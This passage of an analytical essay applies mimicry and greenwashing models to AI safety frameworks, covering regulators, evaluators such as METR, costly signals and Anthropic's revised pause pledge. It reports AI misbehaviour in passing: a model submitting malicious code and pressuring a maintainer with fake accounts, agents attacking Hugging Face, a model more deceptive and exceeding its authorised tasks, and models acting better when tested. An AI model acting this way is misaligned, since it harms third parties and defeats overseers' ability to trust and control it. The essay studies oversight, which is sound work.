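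A federal investigation is at an earlier stage. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It declined to comment further, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the inquiry concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts, but the agency had not specified any conduct or found any wrongdoing.

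Brinsa distinguishes the FTC's legal tests for deception and unfairness. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An empty framework that misleads customters might count as deceptive, and a practice that harms people who never saw the framework might count as unfair. The FTC had not said which test it would apply.

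These cases fit the Batesian mechanism only partly. Bonta opened a formal investigation in response to the Hugging Face attack, not because too many frameworks had turned out to be empty. An accident gives a regulator a victim, evidence and public support, which lowers *k* and raises *b* for that developer alone. The FTC's inquiry is less clearly a reaction to the attack, since officials told reporters that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If most challenges follow accidents, an imitator that has not had one may go unchallenged however common imitators become.

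### When pressure produces silence

Lyon and Maxwell show how a company might respond to such pressure by saying less. In their model, a company has two activities, each of which succeeds environmentally with probability *r*. The manager learns each result with probability *θ* before deciding what to report. The manager can hide a result but cannot lie about it, so greenwashing here means reporting a success while hiding a failure. An activist investigates companies that report one success and nothing else, and punishes any it catches hiding a failure.

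Without an activist, a company with one success and one failure always reports only the success. If the expected punishment from an activist exceeds the most the company could gain from this greenwashing, the greenwashing disappears. The company then reports both results if *r* is below 1/(2 − *θ*) and neither if *r* is above it.

Suppose a company has a 75% chance of success in each activity. If its manager has a 50% chance of learning each result, the threshold is 67%, so the company stays silent. Investors already expect it to do well, and they can believe it reported nothing because it knew nothing. If the manager has a 90% chance of learning each result, the threshold is 91%. Silence would then look like a cover-up, so the company reports both results. A company with poor prospects also tends to report both, because investors expect failures anyway and a success is good news.

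Activists may therefore silence companies that perform well but measure their performance badly. Lyon and Maxwell add that activists often leave quiet companies alone. At a summit in Johannesburg in 2002, activists denounced BP, which talked a great deal about global warming. Exxon, which was openly sceptical about climate change, attracted less attention.

Pressure can also increase disclosure. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave environmental issues in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell interpret this as a response to closer scrutiny. Similarly, days after the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents like OpenAI's. But Anthropic had only just found its incidents by searching old records, so it may have disclosed more because it knew more.

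The model holds performance fixed and covers only what companies report. It also rules out lying, whereas a developer with an empty framework may make false claims. Its result about silence still applies to an honest developer that is unsure whether it has kept every promise. If outsiders punish any mismatch between promise and practice, publishing less is the safe choice. Developers may also hesitate to invite outside reviews, because a reviewer's files could become evidence against them. The FTC plans to request information from METR, which has reviewed safety incidents at AI companies.

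The washing share can rise or fall when developers withdraw their frameworks. In the table, twenty developers start with published frameworks, and those that withdraw theirs do not change how they work.

| Who withdraws a framework | Originals still publishing | Imitators still publishing | Washing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Four imitators | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| Three originals and two imitators | 9 | 6 | 40% |
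| Four originals | 8 | 8 | 50% |

The washing share falls only if imitators make up more than 40% of the developers that withdraw. In every row, eight developers fail to practise safety, so a lower washing share would make published frameworks more trustworthy without making the industry safer. If four originals withdrew, the share would rise above the 40% ceiling, and outsiders would have reason to challenge the eight originals that still published frameworks and practised safety.

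Large developers in California cannot lawfully withdraw their frameworks, but they can replace precise promises with vague ones. Such a framework would still count as published, but it would contain fewer promises that outsiders could check or the developer could break.

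## What it costs to tell practice from paper

Vague promises raise the checking cost, *k*, but precise ones can also be hard to check if the evidence is inside the company. Checking is easier for many predators, which can test a suspect animal without eating it.

### Birds that taste first

*Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* tested when wild birds taste prey before deciding whether to eat it. The researchers put out 4,800 mealworms in twelve parks, six in Nanning in southern China and six in Kyoto in Japan. Mealworms on squares of one colour were all edible. Those on squares of another colour were either bitter with quinine or edible imitators, and the share of imitators varied between parks from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. After two hours, the researchers collected the remaining mealworms and counted those that a bird had attacked but not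 finished.

Birds left the most mealworms unfinished when 40% or 60% of those on the second colour were imitators, because colour is least informative at those proportions. When nearly all the mealworms on that colour are bitter, or nearly all are edible, a bird can act on the colour alone.

The peak appeared in both cities, but each city had only one park per proportion, so an unusual park could have distorted the result. When the researchers counted rejections as a share of attacks, only Kyoto still showed a peak. In Nanning the share fell as imitators became more common, as it would if the birds tasted everything they attacked and rejected whatever was bitter.

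A bird loses little by tasting a mealworm, but it can badly injure the mealworm even if it then rejects it. Birds typically punctured the body of a rejected mealworm, pulled off its head or ate part of it. A check on an AI developer could also do harm, for instance by exposing security arrangements that an honest company had good reason to keep secret.

Some birds can tell prey apart by sight and rarely need to taste it. For *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) printed model insects ranging in stages from a fly to a common wasp and fixed them to the lids of small dishes in a wood in Cambridge. Over three weeks, wild great tits learned that dishes marked with a fly held a mealworm and dishes marked with a wasp were empty. On the first day, they opened both kinds about equally often. In the last three days, 88% of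 the first 15 dishes they opened at each feeder had a fly on the lid.

The researchers then added the in-between insects, all with food underneath. After about ten days, the tits were going to every kind of copy sooner than to the true wasps. This included copies that were 75% wasp, which look more like a wasp to people than any living hoverfly does. Those copies were still better protected than ones that were half wasp or less.

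A copy must therefore be very close to the original to fool an experienced bird that can compare the two. Other predators, especially crab spiders and mantises, were worse at telling the insects apart. The tits became less choosy in a second experiment, in which most of the new insects resembled wasps. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the birds were less motivated because the task had become so hard.

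In the first experiment, the tits chose among more than 3,000 marked dishes and got immediate feedback from each one they opened. Readers of a dozen or so safety frameworks have no comparable way to learn which features distinguish practice from pretence.

### What makes a check cheap

The equivalent of tasting a safety framework would be a quick check of practice that a sound developer passes without harm. An outsider might pick one released model and ask for the dated results of a test the framework requires and the record of the decision that followed. A developer that follows its framework should have both. An imitator would have to refuse the request or forge the documents, and its staff might know about the forgery.

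The ceiling formula assumed that a challenge falls on real and empty frameworks alike. Checking first changes that. Suppose that a check exposes a fraction *d* of empty frameworks and wrongly discredits a fraction *w* of real ones. The outsider then gains *b* with probability *qd*, loses *c* with probability (1 − *q*)*w*, and always pays *k*. The ceiling becomes

*q\** = (*k* + *wc*) / (*db* + *wc*).

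If *d* and *w* are both 1, this is the original formula. If the check never discredits a sound developer, *w* is zero and the ceiling is *k*/(*db*). The table gives that ceiling for *b* = 10.

| Cost of one check, *k* | Finds every empty framework | Finds half | Finds a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | No limit |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | No limit |

With *k* = 1, a perfect check lowers the ceiling from 40% to 10%, because outsiders no longer risk accusing a sound developer. But a cheap check can be worse than an expensive one if it misses most empty frameworks. A check that costs 0.5 and finds a tenth of them sets the ceiling at 50%, while one that costs 4 and finds them all sets it at 40%.

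### Reading the document

Reading a framework is the easiest check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed an early method for doing this systematically. Graders mark a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, using 21 indicators as a guide. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Three concern whether the company will follow it: how hard the promises are to keep, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the people responsible have enough power. The other two concern whether outsiders can understand and scrutinise the framework.

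The three criteria about following the framework matter most for estimating what share of developers are safety-washing, but they are probably the hardest to judge from a text. A framework may give a safety officer the power to stop a release, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone would obey. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that grading them takes judgement, which may limit who can do it credibly.

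"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to use its rubric. Outside researchers could grade the frameworks in a survey, or they could grade them, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. The rubric could also be used in an audit, where the grader sees confidential information and talks to key staff. An audit gets closest to what the company does, but it costs more than grading the framework from its text.

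Alaga and colleagues hoped that public grades would make companies compete to have the best safety framework. They also warned of safety-washing, and said that the public might struggle to tell how good a framework is without third-party verification. Grades based on the text alone could make this worse, since an imitator can copy the wording of the highest-scoring framework. Reading the frameworks would still take little effort, but it would expose fewer imitators, so the limit on their number would rise.

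Developers also publish documents much longer than their frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends more than sixty pages on the danger that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, pose in high-stakes settings. A long report takes longer to check, but it can contain admissions of failings. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses the report's passage about AI agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Readers learn of such failings only if the company includes them, and they cannot tell how many it left out.

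### Testing the models

An outsider can test some promises without the developer's help. If a developer promises not to release a model that assists with cyberattacks, a tester can ask the released model to assist with one and see whether it refuses. This test might cost 1 on the scale used here and expose half of the developers that break such promises, which would give a ceiling of 20%.

The method works less well for promises about what happens before release. For example, nobody can check a promise to halt development by questioning a released model. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that this may be more common than it believes.

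A bad test result does not prove that a framework is empty, either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The result is worrying evidence about the model, but a developer could follow its framework faithfully and still produce a model that does this when its safeguards are off.

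*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called in September for American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. Rivals would be skilled testers with a motive to find real faults, but also to exaggerate small ones. If their tests cost 1, exposed half of the imitators and wrongly discredited a fifth of sound developers, the ceiling for customers who acted on the results would be 33% instead of 20%.

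### What staff can disclose

An employee's disclosure helps outsiders decide where to look. Suppose that 20% of frameworks are empty, and that outsiders have good reason to challenge a developer only if the chance that its framework is empty is above 40%. In a given year, someone raises an alarm at 30% of the companies with empty frameworks, and a mistaken or malicious alarm at 5% of those with sound ones. Among companies with an alarm, 60% have empty frameworks, which is above the threshold, so outsiders have good reason to challenge them.

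If fear of retaliation reduces the rate of true alarms from 30% to 10% and the rate of false ones stays at 5%, only a third of companies with an alarm have empty frameworks. That is below the ceiling, so outsiders would do better to ignore the alarms. Weak protection for staff therefore reduces the number of true alarms and makes those that remain less convincing.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who is unsure whether the law covers them may stay silent.

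### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can see more if the company lets them in, though the terms of their access affect what the public learns. The terms of METR's access to Anthropic, for example, changed during 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that a February report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research.

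On 20 October METR published a second assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

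The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic. But the internal version was still Anthropic's own account, so the reviewers could not confirm from it how well the monitoring worked in practice or whether the company had left out anything important.

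Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept their conclusions. When a company has a veto, readers have more reason to doubt praise than criticism, because they do not know which other reviews it blocked.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced new terms that give a team from METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But the company can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

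METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. This permission mattered in November for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

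Greater access did not settle every question. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. If-then commitments depend on such judgements, and a company can honestly conclude that it has not reached a threshold when an outsider suspects that it has. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the other report also had several plausible interpretations.

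Requests from evaluators can improve a company's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of model tests and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. The search missed some records of tests with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling records for METR. Those records contained a fourth case, from January.

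The company then searched about 481 million records in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The method resembles a predator tasting prey before eating it, since a crude test of every record made a closer look at the flagged ones practical. An outside evaluator with access to the records could use the same method, but if it relied on the developer's own model, it would have to consider whether that model was reliable for checking its developer.

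Hiring six expert evaluators is expensive, but other people can use their findings. Suppose an inside evaluation costs 4 and exposes 80% of empty frameworks. If each customer had to pay for one, the ceiling on the share of imitators would be 50%. Reading a published result might cost a customer only 0.5, which would lower the ceiling to about 6%. If redactions or doubts about the evaluator halved what the reader could learn, the ceiling would still be only about 13%.

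Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

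METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence against the idea that METR only protects the company. The point about authority is harder to answer, because inspections deter pretending only if developers expect them to continue, and here the company under inspection can end them. A law could prevent that. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives that would make leading developers accept outside evaluators.

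Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. If so, more access alone will not make them checkable. Cotra wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. This would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The redactions in November show how far a developer's commercial interests can conflict with publishing such evidence.

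When some developers admit evaluators, outsiders can also learn something about the developers that don't. Suppose that three of twelve frameworks are empty and that six of the nine honest developers admit evaluators. Half of the remaining six frameworks are then empty. If outsiders have reason to challenge developers when more than 40% of their frameworks are empty, they now have reason to challenge the six that nobody has inspected. Three of those six are honest and may have refused only because they are small or have secrets to protect.

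### Signals that are costly to fake

A developer can sometimes show that it practises safety by giving something up. Suppose that any developer would lose 8 units of revenue by withholding a dangerous model. A developer that cares about safety would also avoid harm that it counts as a loss of 5, so its net loss is only 3. An imitator that does not care loses the full 8. If withholding the model earns trust worth 5, only the developer that cares will do it, and the public can tell the two apart. If the trust is worth 10, both will withhold the model, and if it is worth less than 3, neither will. In this example, withholding is therefore an informative signal only when the trust is worth between 3 and 8.

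OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is a possible example. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

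An outsider can reasonably infer that OpenAI runs such tests and that a bad result can stop a release, which no one could learn from its framework alone. The published framework may not have been the reason, though, because a company can have internal standards that it never publishes. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI had released earlier models that had similar results.

Other motives could also explain the decision. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, whatever its developer thinks about safety. OpenAI was also under legal pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and another incident would have strengthened the case against it. OpenAI may have given up fairly little, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

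These motives weaken the signal but don't eliminate it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer's framework is empty, and that a developer with a real framework would shelve such a model 80% of the time. If an imitator would shelve it only 10% of the time, news of the decision lowers the chance that the framework is empty to about 8%. If commercial and legal worries would lead an imitator to shelve it 40% of the time, the chance falls only to 25%.

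Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also appealed to costly acts in October, when he replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed actions that seemed to conflict with the company's safety message. Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters on biological information, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were costly, but adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the decision.

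An outsider who sees only such a list cannot tell how often the company chose profit over safety in less visible decisions. Costly signals take the audience little effort to assess because the developer makes the sacrifice, but the developer also chooses which signals to send.

### Companies design, public bodies verify

A public body can choose what to check without the developer's permission. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and twelve others wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, sets out how such checks could work with rules that companies design themselves. They argue that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait.

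Their answer, which they also see in SB 53, is to let AI companies design their own safety practices, because the companies have much of the technical expertise. The companies must then disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies verify their claims about the risks and how well the practices work. This is more ambitious than checking whether a company keeps its word, since an official could also find that the company had followed a practice that didn't work.

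Under this approach, officials decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and that decision largely determines *k*. If a framework has to name each test, the date by which the company will run it and the person who will act on the result, an inspector can check it quickly. A framework that only commits the company to "appropriate" testing could take months to dispute. But because the technology changes so fast, a more detailed framework may go out of date sooner.

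Verification also needs people to do it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Two bills that California's governor signed in September 2026 could help. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

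If developers pay these auditors, the public spends less on checking, but an auditor that depends on a developer for work has a reason to overlook problems. A state agency that pays for inspections avoids this conflict, though it has to compete with AI companies for the same experts. After finishing their work on the report *Trust but Verify*, one of its thirteen writers joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group joined OpenAI. Because they moved afterwards, this is not evidence of bias, but a regulator could lose its inspectors in the same way.

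Finding a broken promise is also of little use if it has no consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies have to fix the problems it finds. In the ceiling formula, verification lowers *k*, but *b* depends on what happens afterwards. If an inspector exposes an empty framework and the developer carries on as before, *b* is close to zero, and even a very easy check is not worth making.

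## Whether the public remembers broken promises

A broken promise does a developer little harm if its customers, investors and staff soon forget it. Memory also matters in butterfly mimicry, because a bird leaves imitators alone only for as long as it remembers eating a bad-tasting original. People who feel let down by an AI company, however, remember an imitator.

### What a bird remembers

In 1964 James Huheey modelled a predator's memory with a single number, *n*. After tasting an original, the predator avoids the next *n* − 1 animals that look the same, whether originals or imitators. Then it forgets, and attacks every lookalike it meets until it tastes another original. The nastier the original, the larger *n* is.

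Let *p* be the share of originals among the lookalikes. A predator that attacks every lookalike makes 1/*p* attacks on average before it has bitten an original, counting that last bite. It then passes over *n* − 1 animals. Each cycle therefore covers 1/*p* + *n* − 1 animals, and the predator attacks 1/*p* of them, so the share it attacks is

1 / (1 + *p*(*n* − 1)).

If *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 21, the predator attacks five animals on average and ignores the next twenty, so it attacks 20% of them. If *n* = 6, it attacks five and ignores five, or 50%. Imitators are therefore much safer when predators have long memories. They are also safer when originals are common. With *n* = 21, reducing originals from 20% of the lookalikes to 5% raises the share attacked from 20% to 50%.

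According to *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, Huheey's rule agrees very well with experimental results, but critics object that memories should fade with time, not with the number of animals met. Under Huheey's rule, extra imitators bring a bird's next attack sooner, because the bird passes up only a certain number of animals before attacking again. If its caution instead lasts for a set time, such as a day, extra imitators cannot shorten it. This helps to explain why the number of imitators hardly mattered in the paper's own simulation, where predators forgot over time.

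Mikaberidze and Haque (2008), in *Survival benefits in mimicry*, also let memories fade gradually. In their model, each attack moves a predator's chance of attacking towards a level that suits the prey it has just eaten, while forgetting pulls the chance back towards 50%, the level for an inexperienced predator. They found that a good-tasting imitator can benefit most when imitators are a small but not negligible share of the prey. Solving their equations for one case shows that the disguise cuts an imitator's risk at each encounter from 71% to 27% when imitators are a tenth of the prey, and from 91% to 54% when they are half. When imitators are extremely rare, the disguise cuts the risk only from 50% to 22%, because predators have hardly learned that the undisguised form is good to eat.

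A predator could also judge the odds that its prey is an imitator without keeping count. Dill had a blindfolded person search a table for sandpaper discs. Some were imitators, which were safe to pick up. The rest were originals, and picking one up brought a squirt of vinegar in the mouth. The person picked up 15% of the discs they touched when nine in ten were originals, and 57% when one in ten was.

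These accounts disagree about how caution fades, but in all of them the originals create it and the imitators benefit.

### What the public remembers

Relying on a developer that keeps its promises harms nobody, so people are more likely to remember relying on one that breaks them. Reversing Huheey's rule gives a rough illustration of the consequences, but nobody appears to have measured the rule's terms for AI.

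Suppose that an outsider deals with one developer after another and trusts each published framework until one lets them down. A fraction *q* of the frameworks are empty, and *d* is the chance that an empty framework's failure comes to light while the outsider is relying on it. On average this happens once in every 1/(*qd*) developers that the outsider trusts. The outsider then distrusts the next *n* − 1 developers, honest or not. The share of developers that the outsider trusts is therefore

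1 / (1 + *qd*(*n* − 1)).

The table gives this share for *n* = 11, so that each failure leads the outsider to distrust the next ten developers.

| Washing share *q* | 1 in 100 failures comes to light | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% | 29% |
| 80% | 93% | 56% | 20% |
| 100% | 91% | 50% | 17% |

When one failure in a hundred becomes public, outsiders still trust 91% of frameworks even if every framework is empty. Suppose an empty framework is worth publishing only if outsiders trust it at least two-thirds of the time. If one failure in ten becomes public, publishing an empty framework stops being worthwhile once half the frameworks are empty. If only one in twenty does, it remains worthwhile even when all of them are empty.

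A long memory can make up for rare exposure, because only the product of *d* and *n* − 1 matters. If half the frameworks are empty and one failure in a hundred comes to light, trust falls to 67% when the outsider distrusts the next hundred developers instead of the next ten. Forgetting therefore leads birds to attack more imitators but leads the public to trust more of them.

Honest developers still matter in this version, but only because they make failures rarer. When the limit is one half, each honest developer leaves room for one imitator. If distrust lasts for a fixed time, however, the number of honest developers no longer matters. Suppose that six developers have empty frameworks, that each is exposed on average once in twenty years of public trust, and that any exposure makes the public distrust all frameworks for a year. A period of trust then lasts 3.3 years on average, so the public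 trusts frameworks about 77% of the time, whether there are six honest developers or sixty. Each imitator would still reduce the time for which the public trusts the others, but the number of originals would not limit the number of imitators, as it must for the weak version of the conjecture to hold.

For AI, it is probably more realistic to assume that the public's memory of broken promises fades with time, because most people learn about developers from the news and do not deal with a dozen of them in turn.

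### Companies have names

A bird that eats a harmless butterfly can learn only about its pattern. The public knows companies by name, so it can behave like Rosenstock's shopper, who stops trusting the shop that cheated but still trusts the others.

If only one exposure in ten makes outsiders distrust other developers, the effect on those developers is the same as if exposures were ten times rarer. With half the frameworks empty and one failure in ten coming to light, outsiders would then trust 95% of the unexposed developers instead of 67%, and negative frequency dependence would almost vanish.

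Imitation can also be less attractive when the public can identify developers by name. A company exposed as an imitator then bears more of the damage itself, which corresponds to a larger loss, *L*, in the inspection game, and an honest developer can earn a reputation that a rival cannot acquire just by publishing a similar document.

Anthropic's chief executive relies on reputations of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is his own account of his strategy, and a rival that wants to please recruits might adopt the practice or only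 start talking about it.

*Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) models what happens when investors remember each company's record. Each company has a true environmental value, which investors cannot see, and a public score from a rating agency. The company can raise its score by becoming greener or by communicating more, truthfully or not. The agency gradually moves an inflated score back towards the true value. Occasionally, a controversy reveals part of the gap between the two at once, and investors then demand a higher return for holding the company's shares.

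This penalty reduces the amount of greenwashing but does not determine whether companies greenwash at all. They do so if green claims cost little enough compared with real improvement, if outsiders know little enough, or if the company is impatient enough. Investors' preference for green companies adds to the temptation, and the penalty offsets some of it. The penalty works better when journalists and others find more controversies. Better ratings also reduce greenwashing, but in much the same way as the penalty, so combining them reduces it by less than the sum of their separate effects. If the same holds for AI developers, investigators would be more useful than better grades for safety frameworks where investors already punish broken promises.

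The effect of investors' concern for the environment also depends on whom they punish. Cartellier and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 paper by Chen, in which greenwashing penalises all companies, including those that did not greenwash. In Chen's paper, the more investors care about the environment, the less good they do, but the reverse holds when investors can single out the offender. Remembering which companies broke their promises therefore weakens the Batesian limit on the number of imitators but gives each company a better incentive to behave well.

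The evidence for the model is indirect, because nobody can observe greenwashing itself. Using monthly data on global companies from December 2015 to December 2022, Cartellier and colleagues estimated that the average flow of environmental communication was positive 98.8% of the time. Companies also communicated more after their scores fell. Both findings fit the model, but honest companies might communicate in the same way.

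### How the promise to pause changed

The clearest test of public memory so far is Anthropic's promise to pause training. When Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it said the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage. The table lists the main changes, most of which appear in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

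| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safety procedures fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the rule against training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, but moved full testing from every three months to every six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
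| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit |

Some earlier changes loosened the policy, but none attracted as much attention as version 3.0. The series of small revisions resembles Rosenstock's shrinking bushel, except that Anthropic published each change and kept the old versions online. It also reported some of its own lapses. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

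Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for version 3.0. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in safety rules than in competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

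The company said it could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It chose to promise less rather than publish something closer to an empty framework.

Anthropic also argues that pausing on its own could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Under version 3.4, it promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead over its competitors but still lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all the competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safety measures fall short of theirs. Elsewhere it says that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

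These conditions are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic itself says it will often lack the information to know whether one of the situations applies. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to know what Anthropic believed about its rivals' unreleased models. The old promise was also hard to check, but it depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four cited competitors. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's collection of evidence, told Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that OpenAI had attached conditions similar to Anthropic's, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those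 commitments entirely". Nong also said that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same. That is too strong, because version 3.4 also covers the case where Anthropic is well ahead, and leaves it free to pause in other cases.

The institute's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost". They objected that companies calling for a coordinated pause don't say what would trigger it or who would judge, and that none is willing to go first. This answers part of Anthropic's argument. A lone pause may well achieve little, but conditional promises achieve nothing if every company waits for the others. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The criticism should therefore be treated with some care,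 but Anthropic's own documents confirm the change in its case.

It is less clear whether Anthropic broke a promise. It changed the policy openly, and said it was doing so before its models reached the higher levels. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. Outsiders can no longer learn whether the company would have paused under the old rules. When a company drops a promise before it becomes difficult to keep, outsiders can hardly tell whether the company ever meant to keep it.

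Some people had thought that Anthropic could not simply revise its promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied that Anthropic's employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company. The critic considered the failure real, even though the published text had always allowed revisions.

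### Who reacted

Investors did not visibly punish the change. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pledge, and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That was the largest initial public offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Nobody can observe what the valuation would have been under the old policy. Some investors may have welcomed the end of a promise that could have halted the company's work. Cartellier and colleagues assume that investors dislike a gap between image and practice, but this may not be true of most people who buy shares in AI companies.

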